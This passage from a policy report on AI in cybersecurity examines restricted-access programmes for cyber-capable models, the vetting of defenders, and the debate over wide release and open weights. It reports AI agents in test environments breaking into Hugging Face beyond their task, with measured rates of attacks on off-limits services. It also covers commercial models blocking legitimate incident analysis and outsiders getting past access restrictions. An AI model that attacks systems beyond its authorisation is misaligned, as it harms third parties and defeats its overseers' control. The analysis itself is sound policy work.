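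But new code is also where defenders' advantages are greatest. A developer who finds a flaw before release doesn't need users to install a patch, and attackers never get one to study. Murphy and Stone cite a case where Google's AI found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, early enough for it to be fixed before release. Anthropic reports that many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to check code before release. A model that finds flaws can also help train one that writes code, and Schneier thinks code reliably free of vulnerabilities would give defenders an enormous advantage.

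Whether AI-written code makes software more or less secure depends on how many flaws remain at release, rather than how many the first draft contains. If developers write four times as much code but remove 95% of its flaws before release, fewer flaws reach users than if they had written the original amount and removed 75%. Large software makers can insist on checks to find these flaws, but an office worker who asks a chatbot for a small web application may not know that such checks exist.

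Schneier expects new software to favour defenders but is less confident about old software. Many internet-connected cameras, fridges and industrial controllers run code that no security team maintains, and some cannot be updated. He suggests protecting these devices with AI systems that inspect incoming traffic and block attacks before they arrive.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

The methods so far are meant to find a larger share of the flaws. Another approach is to build software in which certain kinds of flaw cannot occur, which lowers *N*. Much of the world's critical software is written in C or C++, which let a program read and write memory with few checks, so a small mistake can let an attacker overwrite data or run code. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. Either the compiler rejects the faulty program, or the program is stopped when it tries to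 use memory outside its proper bounds.

In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach (2026) attributes roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows to memory-safety flaws. If the same share held for the 100 flaws in the worked example, a rewrite that removed every memory-safety flaw and added no new flaws would leave 30, and the attacker's worst case would fall from 25 usable flaws to 7.5. Trailing-edge organisations would still have to install the new version, but they would then have fewer urgent patches to miss.

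Cost has been the obstacle to rewriting old code in memory-safe languages. Mozilla helped to develop Rust, one such language, and still says it can't halt other work to rewrite decades of C++. IFP (2025), an American think tank, proposed using AI to translate such code cheaply. The translated program has to behave exactly like the original for legitimate users, run about as fast, and remain readable to the people who maintain it. An agent can test the first two requirements by running both versions side by side, and agents do well at work with such clear feedback. However, old programs often have incomplete tests, and other software may depend on undocumented behaviour. Anthropic's June announcement lists rebuilding old code in memory-safe languages among its model's abilities, but gives no example of a finished rewrite.

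Memory-safe languages don't remove every memory flaw. Mythos Preview found one in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. This software keeps cloud customers apart on shared hardware. A malicious customer could have used the flaw to crash the host machine, though the model failed to turn it into a full exploit. Such flaws remain possible because code that controls hardware has to handle raw memory addresses, so these languages let programmers switch off the protection where they need to. In Rust, programmers have to mark these sections as unsafe, which at least shows reviewers where to look.

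A memory-safe version of PHP would probably have prevented the flaw that let attackers run code in October 2026, but other flaws have nothing to do with memory. In the British government exercise, one project's automated workflow ran commands contained in a stranger's comment. The workflow handled memory correctly and worked as written, so memory safety would not have helped.

Formal verification can cover more kinds of flaw. Someone states a property precisely, for example that no user can read another user's records. A computer then checks a mathematical proof that the code has this property for every possible input, whereas fuzzing tests only some inputs. Writing the proofs has taken so much skilled labour that few projects have attempted it. AI suits the task because the checker rejects faulty proofs, so a model can make many mistakes without making the software less safe. But a proof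 covers only the stated property, so it can miss flaws that nobody thought to rule out.

By 2026 there was considerable support for these methods. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026) reports that Microsoft's David Weston told the Black Hat security conference in August that traditional defences relied on vulnerabilities being scarce, and that AI was ending that scarcity. He said companies should build safer software instead of only reacting with patches. Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson make a similar case in NYU's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off*, and also recommend sandboxing, which confines a program so that a break-in does less damage. Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States Part 2 Scaling* (2026) recommends a task force to bring formal methods to the most critical American companies,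 with memory-safe languages as a first step where resources are short. These recommendations are better evidence of where experts want software to go than of how soon AI will get it there. Murphy and Stone think verifying all software may be realistic for some well-equipped companies but not for most.

Attackers would still have other ways in if code improved. Zalewski says that even before AI, companies generally weren't hacked through zero-days; their larger problems were forgotten machines, missing patches and human behaviour. He thinks AI gives attackers a more lasting advantage in phishing, since writing a convincing email to a particular executive is much easier than reliably detecting one. Schneier also expects attackers to turn to users and stolen credentials as software improves. For defenders, Zalewski sees great promise in monitoring, because a model could examine every event on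 a company's network, which no company has had the staff to do.

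## The case for giving the strongest models to vetted defenders first

Whether attackers or defenders gain from a new AI model depends partly on who gets it first. Rivals will soon match the developer's model, and some may publish their weights, but until then the developer can choose who uses it. If defenders get the model early, they can repair important software before attackers have an equally good tool. Anthropic gave this reason for launching Project Glasswing in April 2026, predicting that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". In June, it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

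Suppose a widely used program has 100 flaws and a new model can find 90 of them. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, attackers can exploit any of the 90 until users install a fix. If defenders get it early enough to fix all 90, and users install the patches before attackers get the model, attackers will find at most the remaining 10 with it, and perhaps none if it misses the same flaws every time. If users install only half of the patches in time, attackers can still exploit at least 45 flaws.

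The argument only works if the capability will spread anyway, since otherwise it might be safer to give it to nobody. It can hold even if AI doesn't favour defenders in general. If Chismon is right that attackers can put AI to work more easily, defenders have even more reason to start early. But the argument fails if attackers get access through the programme itself, so a lot depends on how developers choose and check their users.

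### How Project Glasswing chose its members

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. They could use it to search their own code and open-source code, and for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with the owner's permission. Anthropic had no plans to release the model to the public.

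Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, partly because the volunteers who maintain open-source software would have to deal with the flaws that members found.

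In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. By then the first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic chose the new members by how much harm an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were software suppliers, whose repairs protect every customer that installs them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

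Even Anthropic considered 200 organisations far too few. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. But before any general release, it wanted safeguards that could reliably block misuse, and it said no developer it knew of had them yet.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public. Fable 5's filters redirected some high-risk security requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5 instead. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company was being deliberately conservative, so some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model.

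In April, attackers had no authorised way to use Mythos Preview. From June, this public release let anyone use a model of the same class, so defenders kept their lead in security work only as long as the public version's filters worked.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic widened access again in August, when it made Mythos 5's security abilities available through partner companies' products. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) also reports a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. Then in October the company folded Glasswing into a larger scheme with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its guide for applicants, sets out the terms for Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and the company's other recent models:

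| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
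| Checks | Identity or business verification | Also evidence of the team's security work | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer | None |

Glasswing members move to the highest level and don't need new approval for current models. Other organisations don't qualify for that level just by running critical infrastructure. Anthropic expects most power and water companies to use Defense Access, because defending a power station rarely requires the most dangerous attack techniques.

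The evidence required for Red Team Access varies by applicant. A penetration testing firm can qualify with a single credential, such as recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Everyone at this level must pass a background check and work on devices the organisation controls, though Anthropic asks the organisation itself to attest that these controls are in place.

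Some activity stays off limits at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and attacks that flood a service with traffic. Members also need separate approval to use the models for customers.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its own series of restricted security models with GPT-5.4-Cyber, also in April 2026. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, admits people and organisations mainly by verifying who they are. Biometric Update reports that individuals show government identification, go through identity checks like those banks use, and supply other signals such as the condition of their device. Persona, an outside company, handles the verification. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona also checks businesses before OpenAI decides whether they are suitable.

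OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview in May. It was mainly a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer security requests, and OpenAI didn't intend it to be much more capable than the public model. OpenAI announced the full version in June in *Daybreak* (2026).

Many defenders were still getting frequent refusals from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI split its programme into two levels. Daybreak Blue gives verified defenders general-purpose models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red adds specialised models for penetration testing and exploit writing. The first new model for Daybreak Red was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to be better at some attack techniques.

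OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures for the difference between the levels. The company wrote a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack, and counted how many each model carried out:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
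| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, becoming a verified defender made almost no difference until OpenAI also approved the organisation for Daybreak Red. OpenAI lists ordinary safeguards for Daybreak Blue members using GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest general model, so a hospital's security team with Blue access gets fewer refusals only on older or smaller models.

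GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is more restricted still. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI started with a small number of approved customers because it feared what the model could do in the wrong hands. These customers need separate approval on top of Daybreak Red. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model Critical, the highest level on its scale of cybersecurity risk. But the general-purpose Astra model had the same rating when it launched in September, and the testing company Irregular found the two models broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps.

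About seven months after Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, an early search with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. Some of the 81 may be in newer code, but the result suggests that one search with a strong model doesn't find all of a program's flaws. Defenders may need a new head start each time a better model arrives.

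Riley reports that Google also gave vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon first when it launched the model in September.

### One request at three levels of access

Companies often want to know whether an attacker could use a newly published flaw on their own servers. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how OpenAI's models handled requests to find this out in May. The flaw was in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, and could let an attacker run code on a server remotely.

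| Access | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public account | Write a working exploit for the flaw | The system flags the chat, or the model refuses and offers to check software versions and write rules for searching logs |
| Verified account | Write a working exploit for the flaw | The model builds a vulnerable practice server and writes an exploit for it |
| Verified account | Run the exploit against a live website | The model refuses and offers a check that doesn't involve an attack |
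| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Run the exploit against a live website | The model builds a tool to attack the site and reports breaking into the practice server |

The public user still gets some help. If the version check shows that a server runs the faulty software, the company can install the patch without proving that an attack would work. A working exploit is more useful when patching would interrupt an important service, or when staff need to confirm that a patch has fixed the flaw.

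In the last example, the user supplied a web address but no proof of owning the site. The model had to rely on the account's approval, even though OpenAI's rules forbid testing systems without permission. OpenAI restricts how members use these accounts and monitors them, but a check on the applicant months earlier is little evidence of who owns a particular website.

Anthropic sets similar limits. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* says public users can search their own source code for flaws, but the company's filters may interrupt them if they try to confirm that an exploit works. Defense Access allows that step. Writing new exploits or attacking a live system requires Red Team Access, and attacking a power grid's control system, even with the owner's permission, requires Specialized Access.

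Verified users give up some privacy in return for fewer refusals. Anthropic normally keeps their data to look for misuse, and by default its staff can review requests that automatic systems flag. Some organisations are already exempt from data retention and can stay exempt for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing an option for eligible organisations to store the data in cloud systems they control.

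OpenAI monitors its verified users too, and approval for Daybreak doesn't exempt them from data retention. By default, it accepts automated requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks. Organisations that are exempt from data retention generally need an additional safety-processing arrangement before they can use Daybreak Red in this way.

### A few important members or many verified ones

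At first, Anthropic gave access to a small group whose software mattered most, while OpenAI set conditions and let people apply. In its spring 2026 action plan, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and limiting access to a few selected organisations.

Anthropic's approach makes sense for widely used software. If Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone who updates the browser is safer, even if they have never heard of Glasswing. But a browser maker can't find a default password at a hospital or a forgotten server at a credit agency. Someone with access to the organisation's systems has to look for them, which is an argument for giving access to a wider group, as OpenAI does.

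A wider group also gives attackers more accounts to steal. Suppose each member organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 22% with 50 members, 63% with 200, and over 99% with 1,000. At the scale that Anthropic thinks defenders need, a leak would be almost certain, and the programme would have to limit the damage from leaks because it couldn't prevent them all. The developer can at least shut down a stolen account and examine what the thief did with it, which it couldn't do with stolen weights.

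By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had become much more alike in how they granted access. Individuals could apply to Anthropic and hope for an answer in two days, while OpenAI was offering its strongest security model to only a few customers. Both now give fewer people access for more dangerous work. This is a sensible compromise, since most defenders don't need to write exploits and the few who do can accept closer supervision. Its weakness is that a defender may have to wait weeks for Red Team Access, while attackers need only hours to exploit the flaw a new patch reveals.

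### What identity checks miss

Checking someone's passport doesn't reveal what they plan to do. A real penetration tester could attack a company that never hired them, and an employee with access could sell it or use it for revenge. Verification still discourages some misuse, because the developer knows whom to report. It deters a local criminal more than a government hacker whose own state would protect them.

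An organisation can also be a front. An intelligence service could probably register a small testing firm, wait a year and hire two certified testers. Anthropic seems to recognise this problem, since it considers whether someone might divert the capability or a government might force a member to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI has tightened its restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure login standards. These rules may keep out some spies, but they can also exclude honest defenders because of where they work.

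Stolen accounts are another problem. OpenAI warned members that their greater access could make their accounts more attractive to attackers, according to an email that one member copied to bubbles.town. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to start using a physical security key, which a fake login page can't copy the way it can a password. Anthropic will require similar protection for Defense Access from 15 December and already requires it at the higher levels. But a key doesn't help if malware takes control of a computer after its owner has logged in, which is one reason to also require managed devices and approved networks.

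The number of people with access can grow quickly once an organisation joins. Anthropic restricts this growth with limits of 75 and 25 users. On its developer platform, every administrator counts towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses its special access until it removes the extra users. Defense Access has no default limit, so a large company could give it to thousands of employees.

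Even an honest user with a secure account can't guarantee that an agent will stay within its instructions. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a task. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only authorised targets. It tested this by giving the model a difficult assignment with easily hacked services nearby that were off limits. Without safety instructions, the model attacked one of these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI saw no violations once it added the instructions.

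That is a large improvement, but a rate of 0.07% would still mean about 70 violations in 100,000 such runs. Real assignments may contain fewer temptations than this test, or more unusual ones.

### The outsiders who used Mythos Preview

The clearest known failure of restricted access happened on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, when a small group in a private Discord chat got into Mythos Preview, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026). One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Hackers had taken information about Anthropic's earlier practices from the AI training company Mercor, and the group used it to guess where to find the model.

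The group kept using the model for at least two weeks. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used it for cyberattacks. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating reported access through a contractor's systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

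Stricter checks on Glasswing's members would not have kept the outsiders out, because they came in through a company evaluating Anthropic's models. Testers, cloud companies and other suppliers may all need access before a launch. Curious outsiders got past the restrictions immediately, and a skilled spy might have done the same in secret. The incident doesn't show that attackers gained anything from Mythos Preview.

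### Private companies decide whom to protect

Axios reports that organisations spent the two months after Glasswing's launch lobbying Anthropic for access, and it calls Anthropic and OpenAI the security industry's new "kingmakers". A security firm with a restricted model may find flaws that its competitors can't, however skilled their staff are. Axios also points out that selective access lets the developers earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals. This gives the developers a commercial reason to admit large customers, though their safety concerns may still be sincere.

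In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, software developer Andrew O'Shei (2026) thinks restricted access is a practical way to buy time. But O'Shei argues that it protects companies that can afford the compliance costs, while the open-source projects those companies rely on have no corporate security budget. Independent maintainers then have to deal with the flaws that other people's AI tools find. These maintainers can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue as individuals, but not for the levels where the models write advanced exploits.

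Both developers subsidise some of these defenders. Anthropic gives credits to open-source developers, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and technical help. The help may matter more than the credits to a trailing-edge organisation, which needs people to check the results and install the fixes.

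Such an organisation can also benefit without joining a programme. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its models on a customer's systems, as long as the firm's own staff run the model and give the customer only finished work, such as repaired code. OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak members from serving customers this way, but has a separate programme for security companies that want to build its models into their services.

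A foreign power company that wants Specialized Access must satisfy the US government as well as Anthropic, and the June export directive showed that the government could also interrupt access after a developer had granted it. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to run such work. Six months later, Anthropic was still deciding whom to admit, with the US government involved at the highest level.

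## The case for wide release of cyber-capable models

The US government's June 2026 export directive took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, and network security professionals quickly protested. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that an open letter led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, had more than 40 signatories within two days. SC Media later counted over 100. The signatories complained that the government had taken the best models away from defenders, while attackers could still get others that did much the same thing.

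According to Stamos, Fable 5 alarmed the White House because it could write a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is real. The signatories said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do this too. Stamos added that only the Mythos models, which Anthropic already restricted, could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. These claims are compatible with keeping Mythos for vetted defenders, but other critics of restriction go further.

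### Saxe's argument

The fullest case for wide release comes from Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Joshua Saxe founded the team at Meta that tests how well AI models can hack, and later co-founded a company called Abundant Security. The argument, published on 1 July, runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers and defenders can use the same model, so the effect of a release depends on who adopts it, how and how fast.
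2. Defenders far outnumber attackers and have much more computing power. They also control the software under attack and can check it before release.
3. Skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into any organisation they choose, so they have less to gain from AI. Defenders are losing, which gives them a strong reason to adopt it quickly.
4. Attackers already have open-weight models that are only a few months behind the closed ones. They can remove the safety training and train the models further for attack.
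5. Attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because the developers' staff watch for misuse and block it.
6. Restricting closed models therefore costs defenders more than attackers. Developers should make these models' security abilities widely available, monitor for abuse and respond to it quickly.

Saxe gives some evidence for the third premise in an earlier essay, *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. Hired testers reached their objectives alarmingly often at the companies where Saxe worked. And if a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, AI should have caused a visible surge in break-ins, but Saxe had seen none by June.

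The premise is probably true of elite attackers, but other attackers would gain more. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter and podcast, Saxe suggested that second- and third-tier state hacking programmes might benefit more than the best ones, and that armed groups with no hackers might acquire a capable programme. Murphy and Stone have a similar worry about criminals who could not previously afford to attack small companies.

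Saxe also told ChinaTalk that criminal gangs adopt new technology at their own pace, so the lack of a surge so far doesn't rule out a later one. Saxe advised policymakers to prepare for three possibilities and treat them as about equally likely: no change, a gradual worsening, or attackers using large numbers of agents. This is much less reassuring than the July essay, which argued against alarm.

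Defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power, but these advantages are very unevenly spread. Saxe contrasts financial companies that have hundreds of security staff with regional hospital networks that may have one IT person and another who has picked up some security. An attacker can target the hospital, and Google's computing power does little to protect the hospital's network. Equifax ignored its own auditors, which also counts against Saxe's claim that losing motivates defenders to adopt AI.

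The claim that attackers avoid monitored services is only partly right. The 2025 espionage campaign ran on Anthropic's service, and the NCSC has described attackers who bought access to models from illegal resellers. Saxe could reply that Anthropic's monitoring caught the espionage group, but by then a few intrusions had succeeded. Monitoring is also weakest at the start of an attack. An attacker can ask a closed model to review an open-source program for flaws, just as its maintainer would, and then carry out the break-in with a model that nobody monitors.

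CEPA, a think tank, makes a related argument that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders behind. But Project Glasswing was meant to create such a delay. The objection holds only if the delay is too short for defenders to make many repairs, or if restriction slows defenders more than attackers.

### Monitored access and published weights

Saxe makes a separate argument for publishing weights. American developers have largely left the market for the strongest open-weight models to Chinese companies. Saxe asks readers to imagine 80% of AI use in liberal democracies running on models that China indirectly controls, with those models executing commands on production servers. Saxe thinks this danger far outweighs the help that stronger American open-weight models would give attackers. Saxe also doubts that the United States and China could cooperate well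 enough to stop the technology from spreading.

People often merge the two proposals under the name of openness, but Saxe's premises support them to different degrees:

| Premise | Wide access to closed models, with monitoring | Publishing the weights of stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders have greater numbers and more computing power | Supports it | Supports it for defenders who can run the model or rent it from a host |
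| Skilled attackers already get in | Supports it | Weaker support, because less skilled attackers also get an unmonitored model |
| Attackers already have capable open-weight models | Supports it | Supports publishing models of about the same strength, but not much stronger ones |
| Attackers avoid monitored services | Supports it | Counts against it, because nobody can monitor private copies |
| Democracies may come to depend on Chinese models | Little bearing | Supports publishing good American alternatives |

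A new open-weight model that only matches what attackers can already download adds little danger. But if the best closed model is several months ahead, publishing its weights gives attackers those months of progress at once. The argument about Chinese models doesn't require publishing the best model. A company that wants a trustworthy model to manage its servers needs one that is good at administration, and that model may be much worse than the best at writing exploits.

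A developer that opens a closed model too widely can tighten the filters or withdraw it, but one that publishes weights can do neither, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stresses in a post on the company's website. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Saxe can imagine a government spending $100 million or even $1 billion to turn an open-weight model into a cyber weapon.

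Some writers seek a middle position. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours openness where developers and governments can manage the risks, and spending to help society cope with misuse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks regulators should consider a model's capability and which controls they can enforce, not only whether it is open.

### The July statement and the startups' letter

In July 2026 the release of Kimi K3 led to reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies responded with a joint statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI soon joined, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations. The full list includes security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, as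 well as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

The signatories asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also asked policymakers not to treat all distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as theft. They admitted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that if more teams have access, they will find and fix more flaws.

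Nearly 200 startups made a narrower appeal in letters sent through the new Little Tech Association to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science chief Michael Kratsios. The startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton signed. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* reports that they wanted strong American open-weight models and continued access to foreign ones, with targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. Their main concern was the cost of building products. Suhail Doshi, a founder and association member, predicted a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies and force the rest to pay Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation".

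Nearly everyone in this dispute stood to gain or lose money. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and the coding company Replit welcomes cheaper models. OpenAI does sell closed models, and two days before the statement, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the company was warning officials about powerful open-weight models. Forlini suggests OpenAI may have signed because it feared the government would start deciding which models companies could offer.

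Anthropic has the opposite interest, since free models compete with the ones it sells. Lawfare cites one anonymous source who claims that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models. Amodei denies in his post that Anthropic has ever advocated a ban. He argues that banning American businesses from using the models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

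Anthropic and the signatories therefore both oppose a ban, and disagree mainly about what evidence a developer should need before publishing a model. The signatories want protections tied to harms that have actually occurred. Amodei wants mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, though his example is biological weapons rather than cyberattacks. Amodei has the better argument about published weights, because the developer can't recall them once evidence of harm appears. Waiting for that evidence is reasonable with a closed model, which the developer can still withdraw.

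### A few closed models as single points of failure

The July signatories also argue that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. An intruder can still breach it, and it can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If most defenders rely on two or three closed models, one failure can affect all of those defenders.

The simplest failure is an interruption like the one in June, but a hidden weakness could be worse. If a closed model regularly overlooks one kind of mistake in login code, and most large software makers use that model to check their products, the mistake survives in all of them, and an attacker who discovers the blind spot can exploit it in each one. Outside researchers can test a closed model by sending it requests, but only on the developer's terms, and they can't examine its internal workings without the developer's permission.

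The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues on political grounds that the current restrictions are excessive and concentrate power.

Published weights solve the problem of interruption, because no company or government can switch off every copy. They help less with inspection, because a model's weights are billions of numbers that a programmer can't read like open-source code, and its developer may not publish the training data that would help to explain them. Saxe's own worry about Chinese models shows this difficulty, since Western companies could check those models before using them if outsiders could reliably find a hidden danger in published weights.

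A popular open-weight model can be a single point of failure too. Thousands of products built on the same weights share the same blind spots, and the original developer can't force the products' owners to install a corrected version. Searching with several different models, open or closed, deals with blind spots more directly. The later search of Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber is some evidence for this.

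### Defenders turned away or left out

The best real example of safeguards getting in a defender's way is Hugging Face. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial models blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

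Hugging Face already had access to the commercial models, so releasing them more widely with the same filters would not have helped. It needed either an open-weight model or advance approval for a less restricted closed one. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers this kind of work, but its two-day target for decisions is too slow for a company that applies during an attack. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial services.

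Other defenders have trouble getting access. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes advanced security tools as a luxury that volunteer maintainers have had to go without, and presents Glasswing as a way to get the tools to them. Saxe also wants access for junior engineers, hobbyists and graduate students, because academics did much of the early work on fuzzing and automatic exploit generation. A student with a good idea has no client references to show a vetting team. Independent researchers also value open-weight models because they can modify the models and study how they work.

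Many public bodies outside the richest countries are in a similar position. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026) warned that most governments and central banks could become dependent on American firms for cybersecurity. Caribou, which writes about technology in poorer countries, describes how a fraud-detection team, a startup advising farmers, and a public-service pilot building a helpline for citizens were using the models on a Friday and had lost access by Saturday under the June directive, through no fault of their own.

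Restricted programmes protect outsiders who install the resulting patches, but they can leave a water company that updates slowly worse off, because attackers learn about flaws from each patch. This is a strong reason to help such organisations, but a weaker reason to give them the most powerful models, since they may not have anyone to act on what a model finds.

Saxe's own list of urgent repairs includes exposed administration pages, missing two-factor authentication, outdated software and accounts with too many permissions. Ordinary tools can find most of these problems, but someone then has to fix them. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies called for wider access for defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). But in their letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*,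 they also ask for money, training and hands-on help for poorly resourced defenders. They recommend cheaper models for most work and frontier models for the hardest problems. They ask governments to speed up the growth of trusted-access programmes, which give much narrower access than publishing weights would.

How many defenders must use a model well for its wide release to reduce average risk depends on what attackers already have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small organisations each face a 4% chance of a serious break-in per year. A wide release raises this to 5% by helping attackers, but organisations that use the model well cut their own risk to 2%. The average risk then falls only if more than a third of them use it well, and the rest are worse off either way. If attackers already have an equally good model, the risk is 5% with or without the release, and every organisation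 that uses the model well lowers the average. Saxe's case for wide release is therefore strongest for abilities that attackers can already get elsewhere, and weakest for a model well ahead of anything they have.

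## The case for running powerful models on an organisation's own premises

Even with full access to a hosted model, a defender has to send it some of the most sensitive material an organisation has. Source code may contain flaws that nobody has repaired, and a network map shows which machines give access to customer records. Incident logs often contain passwords and access tokens, and an attacker could use a list of unrepaired flaws to decide where to start. An organisation that runs the model on its own hardware can keep all of this inside its network.

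An agent sends the model much more than the question its user typed. To investigate a suspicious login, it may search logs and open configuration files, and each result goes to the model as part of the next request. The model's answers can be just as sensitive, since they may explain exactly how to break in. With a hosted model, all this text passes through computers owned by the developer or a cloud company. Encryption protects it in transit, but the provider's machines normally have to decrypt it before the model can process it.

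### What the provider keeps

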